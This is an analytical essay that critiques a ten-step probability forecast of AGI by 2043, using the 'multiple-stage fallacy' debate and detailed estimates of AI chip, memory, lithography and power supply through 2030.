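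AI companies are using up that room quickly. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI will take just under 60% of the wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre lines in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) relays a report that capacity on these lines rose from about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter. TrendForce's later *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) projects that it will reach 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter.

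If capacity averages 160,000 wafers a month over 2026, AI's share would be about 1.1 million wafers. If capacity averages 180,000 a month in 2027 and AI takes 86% of it, that year's figure would be nearly 1.9 million. These totals include wafers for the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres need, but not wafers from the older production lines that still make many of Nvidia's chips. On this rough count, the industry could reach 2 million wafers a year in 2027 or 2028, about a decade earlier than the date in the table.

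Reallocating existing production to AI would not meet the target of 20 million wafers. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* add up to about 3.8 million advanced wafers worldwide for calendar 2025, less than a fifth of the target. Even if every wafer went to AI, total production would have to grow by about 14% a year until 2038. It grew by about half between 2024 and 2025, but one year of growth is weak evidence about the next thirteen. TSMC is also short of cleanroom space, and Chiam and colleagues do not expect it to fully meet demand for the next two years.

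High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging were tighter constraints than wafers in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the same four designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both that year. The 2023 table has no column for either. By March 2026, however, Chiam and colleagues considered wafers the main bottleneck.

The check for power is rougher. At the paper's 2 kilowatts per H100, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would draw 40 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real figure is lower, but AI's power draw has probably passed the 10-gigawatt row and not yet reached the 100-gigawatt row.

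### Which steps still hold the estimate down

AI has advanced furthest on the two software steps. The 60% probability for the algorithms step reflected several disappointments. Robots controlled by neural networks still tripped on flat floors, and ten years of work had failed to produce a simulated worm that could crawl, although a real one has only 302 neurons. Driverless cars were years late, and hospitals were short of radiologists seven years after a leading researcher said people should stop training them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, planned poorly and could not learn continuously.

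Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the learning step a 40% chance because an AGI might have to acquire skills as people do, one attempt after another. It takes 20 to 30 years to produce a chemist or a lawyer, so an AGI that started learning in the same way in the mid-2030s would not be ready until long after 2043. They saw possible ways to avoid this delay, such as realistic simulations, huge sets of recordings of people at work, and many copies that learn in parallel and pool what they learn. They thought it more likely than not that none of these would work well enough in time.

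For work done on a computer, this worry is out of date. OpenAI's agents now complete many research tasks that would take a person several hours, and a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported. None of these models took 20 years to train. The 60% for algorithms also looks too low for such work, although the definition requires reliability at nearly everything people do, including jobs that can't be learned from text. Setting both software steps to 100% raises the forecast to 1.7%.

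**Cost** still lowers the overall probability more than any other step, though 16% now looks too low for mental work. At the paper's prices, $25 rents ten H100s for an hour, which is enough to run an AI at the lowest of the paper's ten levels without any improvement in chips. OpenAI's ten mathematical results cost about $2,000 to generate, the price of 80 hours of human work at $25 an hour. That figure excludes training, and mathematics requires no physical work, whereas the definition also covers nursing and plumbing. Still, it suggests that AI can do expert work for far less than a brain-sized computer would cost.

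With the cost step at 80%, the software steps at 100%, and everything else unchanged, the forecast becomes 8%. If chips and power were also certain, it would be 18%. The effect of the 46% estimate for chips and power therefore depends on the other steps. It lowers the forecast by ten percentage points here, compared with less than half a point in the original.

**Robots** get a 60% probability, and progress in language models is little evidence for or against that estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed $10 of the $25 an hour for the robot's body. If the body lasts 20,000 hours, somewhere between a long-haul truck and a factory milling machine, it can cost up to $200,000. They guessed that Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot might sell for about that, while Tesla was aiming for as little as $20,000 with its own. They were more worried about whether enough robots could be made. If 80% of the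 trillion hours need a robot, factories must make about 40 million a year, and Tesla took 13 years to get from its first sports car to a million cars a year. They invite readers who think AI can transform the economy without robot bodies to set this step to 100%.

**Scale** is harder to judge separately from the rest. The pair expected AGI to arrive, if at all, in the last few years before 2043, which would leave little time to build factories for it. Capable software has come earlier than they expected, which leaves more time to build factories and power stations and has also brought forward the orders that pay for them. Companies bought twenty times as many wafers' worth of chips largely because the models were improving and customers wanted to use them, so the progress in software and the growth in chip production probably have the same cause.

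## The dispute over multiplying conditional steps

A forecast that multiplies the probabilities of ten steps comes out low unless nearly every step is close to certain. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, ten at 80% to 11%, and ten at 70% to 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework like theirs is almost bound to give low odds, and that a good sceptic should ask whether it is fair. Several readers thought it was unfair. Some objected to the method in general, while others pointed to steps that depend on each other. Chip production, for example, is linked to running costs, because the number of chips AGI needs also determines what it costs to run.

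### The "multiple-stage fallacy"

The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and errors of reasoning. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his argument at length and replies to it. Yudkowsky's main example was an article by the statistician Nate Silver about Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him about an even chance at each, which multiplies to just under 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

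Yudkowsky blames such misses on three errors. One is using unconditional probabilities, when the odds for a late stage should assume that the candidate has already survived all the earlier ones. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had estimated Trump's chances of collecting enough delegates in the spring by picturing him as he looked before the voting. Even forecasters who know they should assume the earlier successes may not adjust enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when it happens.

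People also avoid assigning probabilities near 0 or 1, so listing enough stages can push the estimated probability of almost any outcome towards zero, and a forecaster who wants a low answer is tempted to list more. The remaining error is to forget that an outcome can happen without some of the stages. Yudkowsky didn't think this error had mattered much in Silver's case.

Here is an invented example of the first error. A forecaster thinks a candidate facing six stages has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 95% chance of surviving each stage, and a weak one has a 40% chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is then 51%, and using 51% for all six stages gives an overall chance of 1.8%. But a candidate who keeps surviving is probably a strong one, so the correct chance rises from stage to stage: 51%, 60%, 72%, 82%, 89% and 92%. These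 multiply to 15%. A forecaster who is reluctant to give a probability as high as 92% will underestimate the overall chance even after trying to condition properly.

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones. For example, his odds that the cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He saw only one main route to revival, scanning the brain and running it as a simulation, and gave reviving the body itself a less than 0.1% chance. He admitted that his first version had too many categories of miscellaneous failure, which together came to 75%, and said he had since fixed this. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine several unlikely steps succeeding and fully account for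 what their success would imply, which is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

Kaufman still thinks the method is good. Businesses use it to predict how many people will go from a first contact to a purchase, and he says it works much better for them than guessing the overall rate. When the dispute came up again over the 2043 paper, he argued that Yudkowsky had declared a fallacy from two examples. The business comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company can count how many people go from each step to the next, and forecasters have no such data on building chip factories in a world with cheap AGI.

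Some readers of the 2043 paper objected that probabilities can be multiplied only if they are independent. That is wrong when the probabilities are conditional. The rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

holds however closely the steps are connected. The practical difficulty is in estimating the later terms. If several steps succeed that a forecaster thought unlikely, the forecaster should start to doubt the general outlook behind all the estimates, and give more weight to people who expected those successes. A trader who has lost money on three unrelated shares should hesitate over the fourth, even without knowing what went wrong with the first three.

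There is a little evidence that a general outlook does drive such numbers. Joseph Carlsmith's report on the risk of an AI takeover also multiplies conditional probabilities, and reviewers who gave one stage a high probability tended to give high probabilities to others. However, there were too few reviewers for this to be strong evidence.

### Conditioning in the ten-step estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied using unconditional probabilities. Their denial is well supported for the chip step, since their 46% is far above the probability they would give the same build-out on its own. Conditioning lowered some of their other probabilities, because they expected a world close to AGI to face more risk from regulation, war and engineered pandemics.

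In the online discussion of the paper, AI researcher Richard Ngo said the conditioning looked weaker in some steps. The war step, which mostly reflects the risk to Taiwan, assumes that the chip step has succeeded. But if the world has expanded chip production enormously, it probably depends less on Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the paper had perhaps stuck too closely to today's distribution of factories.

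Ngo made a similar point about regulation. Strict rules would slow progress in algorithms and hardware, so success in those steps is evidence that the rules have been mild. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had adjusted in the opposite direction, reasoning that visible progress provokes regulation. Both effects are plausible, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

Erich Grunewald, another reader, objected to the step on economic depressions. The paper uses a historical rate of about one depression in 200 years to get a 10% chance over 20 years, and assumes that about half of depressions would delay AGI past 2043. Grunewald thought that depressions would be less likely in a world where AI was already doing much of the work, and that investors would keep their AI investments even in a severe one. He guessed that only one depression in ten would cause a serious delay. That would raise the probability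 of avoiding such a delay from 95% to 99%, which barely changes the paper's overall estimate.

Sanders answered that if training the first AGI takes 10³⁰ operations or more, that AGI cannot help build the factories needed to train it. He said their estimates allowed for help from weaker AI, but he didn't expect that help to make factory construction dramatically faster.

Even complete overlap among the possible derailments would leave the forecast below 1%. The paper's probabilities of avoiding derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions multiply to 38%. If the paper had ignored every connection between these events, and all the derailments fell within the same 30% of possible futures, the combined probability would be 70%, and the whole forecast would rise from 0.40% to 0.74%.

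On the concern about avoiding probabilities near 1, the ten estimates range from 16% to 95%, so they don't all cluster around 50%. Their geometric mean is 58%. It would have to be 79% for the forecast to reach 10%, and 93% for the forecast to reach 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered the estimates needed for even a 10% forecast unreasonably high.

One critic wanted to drop some steps, including the one about learning faster than humans, because language models already learn language much faster than children do. Sanders replied that dropping a step means treating it as 100% certain, and that self-driving cars had taken longer than teenagers to learn to drive. But a step can be less than certain and still have little effect on the forecast, since a probability of 98% would barely lower the result, while 40% would cut it by more than half.

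### Routes that the ten steps leave out

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also denied that they had neglected other routes to AGI. Their steps don't specify any particular algorithm, and they admit to only one strong assumption, that AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on ordinary silicon chips from expensive factories. That assumption seems safe. The more serious objections concern outcomes in which one of the steps falls short and AGI arrives anyway.

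Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared the method to adding five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The total has a 50% chance of being above its average, but someone who requires all five numbers to be above average would put the chance at 1 in 32, or about 3%. Sanders replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that conditioning doesn't help, because the five numbers are independent and each still has a 50% chance of being above average. He said the mistake is to require all five to be high when a high number can make up for a low one.

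Algorithms and chips can compensate for each other in this way. An algorithm that needs half as much computation also needs half as many wafers, so the amount of chip production required depends on the algorithm. Christiano conceded that the paper allows for some of this, because its cost step covers cases where AGI is far more efficient than the brain. The chip step also averages over a wide range of needs. But he still could not tell what the 60% probability for algorithms referred to, if later steps assign separate probabilities to those algorithms learning quickly and running cheaply.

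He had a similar complaint about war. He argued that a war delays AGI without making it impossible, so a forecaster should add up the delays and accelerations and see whether the net delay pushes AGI past the deadline. Sanders explained that the 70% was the chance that no war delays AGI beyond 2043, which already allows for wars that don't delay it that long. Christiano replied that in that case the list should also include events that bring AGI forward. Grunewald also noticed that the harm from a conflict over Taiwan has its own step, but any boost to AI from the same conflict does not. He put the chance of such a boost at perhaps 20%.

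Ngo turned this into a calculation. The first five steps give about a 1% chance that the world is on track for AGI by 2043 if nothing extreme happens, and then a 38% chance that nothing derails it. He added three events that could put the other 99% of worlds back on track: an international race, an expensive superhuman AI that supplies key breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with money. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one is about 14%, and

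(0.01 × 0.38) + (0.99 × 0.14) ≈ 14%,

which is over 30 times the original estimate. With 1% for each event, the answer is about 3%. Sanders agreed that it was very reasonable to include such events and that they lead to much higher numbers.

The formula is right, and the original estimate leaves out its second term. The 14% is much less reliable because nearly all of it comes from three invented probabilities. Ngo himself pointed out that it is harder to get a world that would miss the deadline by decades to meet it than to make a world that is barely on track miss it.

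Ngo's calculation is also open to the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works, and at 10% each they give 65%. A long enough list of routes, each with a slightly generous estimate, can therefore make almost anything look likely. Routes can also share causes. An international race and an investment boom would probably come together, and if all three of his events occur in the same 5% of futures, his 14% falls to about 5%. People seldom write such calculations down. More often they say that something could happen in many ways, which leaves readers with the impression that it is likely.

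### One unknown behind several steps

The amount of computation that AGI needs affects both the cost step and the chip step. Both fail if an AI worker needs a lot of computation, but if it needs little, it is cheap to run and the world needs few wafers. Success at the cost step therefore makes low computation requirements much more likely, and the probability estimate for the chip step should take this into account.

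Dropping the three most demanding rows of the wafer table, which raised the chip step from 46% to 79%, is a rough way to do this. It is only an illustration, because it treats the four remaining rows as equally likely. The paper's own figures for cost allow a more careful version:

| Operations per second for one AI worker | Probability at first | Chance of costing under $25 an hour | Probability after the cost step succeeds | Wafers to run the AI workforce | Odds of making and powering them |
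|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or fewer | 10% | 98% | 63% | 500,000 | 86% |
| 10¹⁷ | 10% | 48% | 31% | 5 million | 34% |
| 10¹⁸ | 10% | 8% | 5% | 50 million | 3% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10% | 2% | 1% | 500 million | Under 1% |
| 10²⁰ or more | 60% | About 0% | About 0% | 5 billion or more | Under 1% |

The fourth column is the second multiplied by the third, divided by the total, 15.6%. The combined probability of the two lowest levels rises from 20% to 94%. The wafer counts assume the paper's hypothetical X100 chip, and the odds come from the next larger row of its wafer table. Weighting those odds by the fourth column gives 65% for the chip step. Including the chips needed for training would lower this figure, but rounding up to the next row already makes it cautious. Using 65% raises the whole forecast from 0.40% to about 0.56%.

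Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for part of this. They were more than 99% sure that AGI at human cost would need far less computation than a brain, so their wafer calculation assumed workers needing 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁸ operations per second, well below their figure of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ for a brain. Sanders also agreed in the discussion that AI progress, running costs and the amount of manufacturing needed are massively correlated. The largest rows remained in the table mainly because the pair gave a very wide range for training.

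The same unknown probably also affects the algorithms step. In a reply to Christiano, Sanders defined the 60% as the chance of algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. Yet the cost step gives a 40% probability to AGI that needs 10²² operations per second or more. At 10²², a single AGI worker would need ten million H100s, half of all the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If that isn't realistic, success in the algorithms step already rules out the top four levels of computation, and the probability for the cost step rises from 16% to 26%. Together with 65% for chips, this brings the forecast to 0.9%.

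Because the steps share this unknown, evidence about it changes the estimates for several of them at once. Christiano argued that self-driving cars were such evidence, since they run on about 10¹⁴ operations per second. If driving uses even 1% of the brain, the paper's figures imply that driving should take 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per second, at least ten thousand times as many. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change the estimate, because the cars still did worse than people in crowded car parks, heavy snow and places they had no maps for. But he said he could easily be persuaded to lower the figure for the brain somewhat, and that dividing it by ten or a hundred would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the cost step.

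If AGI needs a tenth as much computation at every level of the table and the algorithms step stays at 60%, the cost step rises from 16% to 26%, the chip step from 65% to 78%, and the forecast from 0.56% to 1.1%. Changing only the cost step would raise the forecast to 0.9%.

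## Estimates of how many AI chips can be made by 2030

Cotra extrapolated the supply of compute from prices and budgets, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed the odds of reaching each level of production. Other analysts have instead counted the industry's packaging plants, memory factories, lithography tools and trained engineers. These analysts agree that chip output can grow many times over by 2030, but they disagree about how much it can grow and which input will run short first.

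### Four limits on the largest training run

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. If it did, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow if the other three did not limit it.

| Input | Range (FLOP) | Middle of the estimate (FLOP) |
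|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ |

The middle figure for chips is Epoch AI's median. The other three are simply the midpoints of the ranges, measured in orders of magnitude.

The estimate for power starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, the chips needed 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Power demand would then rise about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

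US data centres seemed likely to have about 90 gigawatts of power capacity by 2030, with 30 gigawatts left for AI. If the largest developer held a third of that 30 and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, that run would have 8 gigawatts. The developer would probably have to link data centres in several regions, because Epoch AI expected a single campus to reach only 1 to 5 gigawatts.

A run of that size also needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million, five times what chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI projected that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, based on plans for packaging and HBM. It assumed that one developer would hold 10% to 40% of the world's chips, use about 80% of them for training, and keep a run going for two to nine months. Its median estimate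 is a run more than four times the target size.

If a developer spent most of its research compute budget on other work, as OpenAI did in 2024, its training run would be much smaller than these limits allow.

Data and latency are looser constraints. The web holds about 500 trillion words of distinct text, and images, video and audio might triple the usable total. Latency limits training because a network has to finish learning from one batch of examples before it starts on the next. Larger batches save time up to a point, beyond which a bigger run takes longer.

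Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030, and that power will probably be the first constraint on larger runs, followed by chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that, if investment continues, chip production could support a training run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030.

Total output is much more uncertain than these conclusions suggest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) applies Epoch AI's growth rates to recent production and estimates that 7.4 million to 144 million AI chips will be made in 2030. If current trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer would then contain about 2 million chips, which is 27% of that year's output at the low end and about 1% at the high end.

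### Why the lowest limit is lower than it looks

A training run needs power, chips, data and time all at once, so the lowest limit determines its size. Suppose each of four limits has an 80% chance of lying above some target. If they are independent, the chance that all four do is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

The chance that all four meet the target stays at 80% if they are perfectly correlated, meaning they always meet or miss it together. It drops to 20% if no two ever miss it together.

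The same calculation works for Epoch AI's ranges if, as a rough approximation, each limit follows a bell curve over orders of magnitude, with an 80% chance that the true value lies within the range. The chance that a limit allows a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is then 50% for power, 84% for chips, 82% for data and almost 100% for latency. The chance that all four allow it is 34% if the limits are independent, and 50%, the figure for power alone, if they are perfectly correlated. If the limits are independent, the median for the lowest of them is about 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly half the lowest figure in the right-hand column of the table.

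That is hard to reconcile with "likely feasible" unless the power estimate is too low. Epoch AI called the estimate conservative because it excluded any special effort to build power stations for AI, even though Epoch AI thought power for a large training run would cost only about 40% as much as the chips by 2030.

Later growth suggests that Epoch AI's power estimate was indeed too low. In the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel expected US data centres to add about 20 gigawatts that year. Patel heads SemiAnalysis, which published *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* and sells this kind of data. If most of the new capacity serves AI and the pace holds through 2030, the US will have over three times the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected. Tripling the power limit raises the chance that it clears the target from 50% to 73%, and the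 chance that all four limits do from 34% to 50%. The chance for all four would be 73% if the limits were perfectly correlated.

The true figure is probably between those two. Investors who expect AI to be profitable pay for both chip factories and power stations, so the supplies of power and chips should rise and fall together. Data and latency are less related to either.

### Packaging and memory in 2025

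Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, which are made into processors. It inferred how many chips the four companies had sold, mostly from their revenue, and added unsold stock. It then calculated how much processor wafer, memory and packaging each type of chip required, including what factories waste on defective units.

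The researchers divided the totals by the world's supply. For logic wafers, they divided TSMC's revenue by its prices and scaled the result up, since TSMC has about 90% of the market. For HBM, they used the memory maker Micron's estimates of the market's size, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, they used reports of TSMC's monthly capacity. Factories make a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before, so the supply figures cover those earlier periods. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation with many random draws from plausible ranges for prices, yields and delays.

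Epoch AI inferred from the resulting shares that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks. The shares alone don't quite establish this, because packaging of this type and HBM have few uses outside AI, so AI chips would take most of the supply even in a glut. But other evidence did point to a shortage. Epoch AI had noted in 2024 that HBM was nearly sold out until 2026, and Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports that Nvidia secured about half of TSMC's packaging output for 2026, leaving its rivals to compete for the rest.

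### How the bottleneck moved

| Period | Input that analysts named as scarcest | What they pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Advanced packaging | TSMC could package only about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 |
| 2025 | Packaging and HBM, or power | AI used over 90% of packaging and HBM; data centres waited for electricity |
| 2026 | 3-nanometre wafers and memory | AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output |
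| 2028–2030 (forecast) | EUV tools | ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028 |

Packaging stopped being the clear bottleneck because TSMC expanded it quickly. TSMC's packaging capacity rose to 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the company aims for 140,000 by the end of 2026, which would be almost a tenfold increase in three years. Each yearly increase is close to or above the top of the 30% to 100% range that Epoch AI had projected for chip production.

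Patel says packaging, power and data centres are much simpler to expand than chip factories. For example, when the local grid could not supply enough electricity, companies put gas turbines next to their data centres. According to Chiam and colleagues, the shortage had moved by March 2026 to the factories that make processors and memory.

Analysts disagree about which input was the bottleneck in some years because several can be almost equally scarce. The podcast's host named power as the bottleneck of 2025, while Epoch AI's figures point to packaging and HBM. Enverus, an energy research firm, still names packaging as the main near-term constraint.

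Relieving one shortage raises chip output only until the next input runs short. A forecaster in 2023 would have been wrong to assume either that packaging would hold back AI for the rest of the decade or that output could grow without limit once TSMC had built more packaging capacity. The inputs that are scarce now take longer to expand than packaging did.

### Taking capacity from phones and laptops

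AI companies can get more chips without waiting for new factories by outbidding other customers. In 2023 Apple bought about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, mainly for phones. It is now moving its phone chips to a newer process, and AI chips are taking over the lines it leaves. SemiAnalysis estimates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers still going to phones would be enough for 700,000 more of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's AI chips, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

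This source of growth runs out once AI uses all of those lines' output. AI's share is projected to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, which would increase its supply by over 40% even if the lines produced no more wafers. Going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%. Epoch AI's 2024 study considered an extreme case in which TSMC gives AI every wafer from its 5-nanometre and newer lines until 2030. The largest possible training run would then grow about tenfold, to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, provided that packaging and memory kept up.

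Memory makers can also switch between customers, but less efficiently, because HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and the ratio may rise to nearly four. Each gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces three or four gigabytes of memory for phones and laptops. Patel estimates that the 12 gigabytes in an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50 and now cost about $150. Makers of cheap phones have less profit to absorb such an increase. He says that the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Oppo have halved their output of cheaper models; the memory they no longer buy goes to data centres.

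AI chips could use ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they would run much more slowly. A stack of the latest HBM sends about 2.5 terabytes a second to the processor. Ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge sends 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, which would leave the processor idle most of the time. Companies also can't quickly turn a memory factory into a processor factory, because the two use different mixes of equipment.

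### Counting lithography tools

Once AI has taken most of the capacity that other products can give up, further growth depends on new factories and the tools inside them. Patel expects ASML's EUV tools, which are used to make both processors and memory, to be the tightest limit from 2028 or 2029.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin chips | 55,000 |
| EUV passes for each of those wafers | 20 |
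| Passes for all of them | 1.1 million |
| Total passes, after adding 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers | About 2 million |
| Wafers an EUV tool processes in an hour | 75 |
| Share of the time it is running | 90% |
| Passes per tool in a year | About 590,000 |
| Tools needed to make a gigawatt of chips a year | About 3.5 |
| Tools in the world by the end of 2030 | About 700 |
| AI chips a year if every tool served AI | 200 gigawatts |

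The 700 tools are the 250 to 300 that chipmakers already had plus new deliveries, which are 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027, and rise to about 100 a year by 2030. These figures do add up to about 700, but a tool delivered late in 2030 makes few chips that year. Counting only the tools in place at the start of 2030 gives about 170 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 drew 1.9 gigawatts and contained about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, Patel's 200 gigawatts is about 180 million H100-equivalents in a single year, nine times the total sold by the end of 2025, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Some chipmaking tools will be needed for phone and laptop chips, but AI does not need all of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of Patel's total.

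ASML's plans roughly support the number of tools. According to ASML (2026), it can make around 65 of the standard model in 2026, plans 30% more for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028. That would be about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, up from 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If output then stayed at 110 a year, chipmakers would have 730 to 780 tools by the end of 2030, enough for 210 to 220 gigawatts a year.

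The assumed tool speeds are harder to reconcile. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives 230 wafers an hour for its newest standard model and 160 for the previous one, while Patel assumes 75. If every tool ran at 230, a gigawatt of AI chips would require only 1.1 tools, and the total would exceed 600 gigawatts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used 160 an hour, so each tool in their estimate finishes about twice as many wafers as in Patel's.

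Actual production suggests Patel's estimate is closer. At 75 wafers an hour, 250 to 300 tools can complete about 150 to 180 million passes a year. Epoch AI estimates that factories made about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers in 2025. At 20 passes each, these wafers took at most 76 million passes, and memory required more. At 230 wafers an hour, the same tools could complete at least 450 million passes, so logic would have used less than a fifth of their capacity. Chipmakers are unlikely to leave machines that cost $300 million to $400 million idle for so much of the time. Older tools are slower, and real production probably falls well short of the rated speed.

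For simplicity, Patel also ignores future improvements to the tools. ASML plans to release a tool in early 2027 that processes 260 wafers an hour, and it sells upgrades for existing tools. If the average speed rose from 75 to 100 wafers an hour, his total would rise from 200 to about 270 gigawatts.

Enverus projects a much lower figure of 25 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. It expects AI to use about 30% of all EUV passes by then, which implies about 83 gigawatts if AI used every pass, less than half of Patel's total. But 25 gigawatts is barely more than Patel expected US data centres to add in 2026, so Enverus's projection looks too low.

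Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* falls in between. It projects that total AI compute will grow from around 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, an average of roughly 60 to 70 gigawatts added each year. It also projects that the shortage of EUV tools will gradually slow the growth of AI compute from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold.

Chipmakers could get around a shortage of EUV tools by returning to older 7-nanometre lines, which can work without them. Patel thinks this may happen if compute becomes valuable enough. Performance would fall by more than the drop in FLOP per chip, because a model would have to be split across more chips, and data moves at least ten times more slowly between chips than within one.

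### Why suppliers build less than their customers want

Patel's forecast for ASML's output depends partly on engineering and partly on how much demand ASML's managers and suppliers expect. A factory or tool plant loses its owner a lot of money if customers don't come. Suppose a unit of capacity earns 1 when customers use it and loses 3 when it sits idle. Adding a unit is worthwhile only if the chance of using it is above 75%, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. A supplier facing these odds builds for a level of demand that it thinks is 75% likely to be exceeded, which can be far below its median forecast.

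The suppliers' own suppliers make the same calculation. If each of three companies in a row builds 80% of what its customer asks for, the last one builds enough for only about half of the original demand. Patel describes a similar pattern in practice, in which OpenAI and Anthropic state what they need, Nvidia orders somewhat less, and some companies further down the chain prepare for half.

Chipmakers have recent reasons for caution. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, so the plants they have started since will not have much room for new tools until late 2027 or 2028. In 2024 TSMC forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year for five years, which Epoch AI converted to about 35% more chips a year after removing price rises. The computing power installed in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024, although better chips account for part of the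 increase. According to Patel, TSMC still prefers to allocate wafers to ordinary processors because demand for them is steadier. When Google asked for more AI chips late in 2025, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for 2026.

Customers can make suppliers more willing to build by taking on some of the risk. If a deposit covers two-thirds of the loss in the example above, the supplier builds whenever the chance of using the capacity is above 50%. Nvidia obtained most of its share of TSMC's output by placing orders early and agreeing not to cancel them.

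ASML's plans show how quickly a supply limit can rise once the supplier is convinced that demand will grow. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, writes in the annual report that the company at first expected AI to raise demand from only a limited group of customers, but saw a much broader build-up by the end of 2025. In March 2026, Patel expected ASML to make a little over 100 EUV tools a year by the end of the decade. Four months later, ASML was considering adding enough capacity to exceed that number in 2028. In October, it said that even its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to add more. Customers were already ordering tools for 2028 and asking about 2030.

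ASML still cannot expand as fast as it likes. Each tool needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on them. But an estimate that treats a supplier's current plans as a physical maximum will be too low if the supplier is still underestimating demand.

### The supply of skilled people

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt looked for a limit that money cannot quickly remove. They argue that a shortage of skilled workers makes it unlikely that manufacturing growth alone will bring the world's cumulative compute above 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034, though they still consider a large expansion plausible.

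This bound of 10³⁶ operations by 2034 is very high. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10²⁹ operations in a year at full speed. If the bound refers to every operation that the world's AI chips could perform by 2034, that stock would have to grow almost fivefold every year to reach it. The stock tripled in 2025, and if it kept tripling every year, the total would be only 1 to 2 × 10³⁴ operations.

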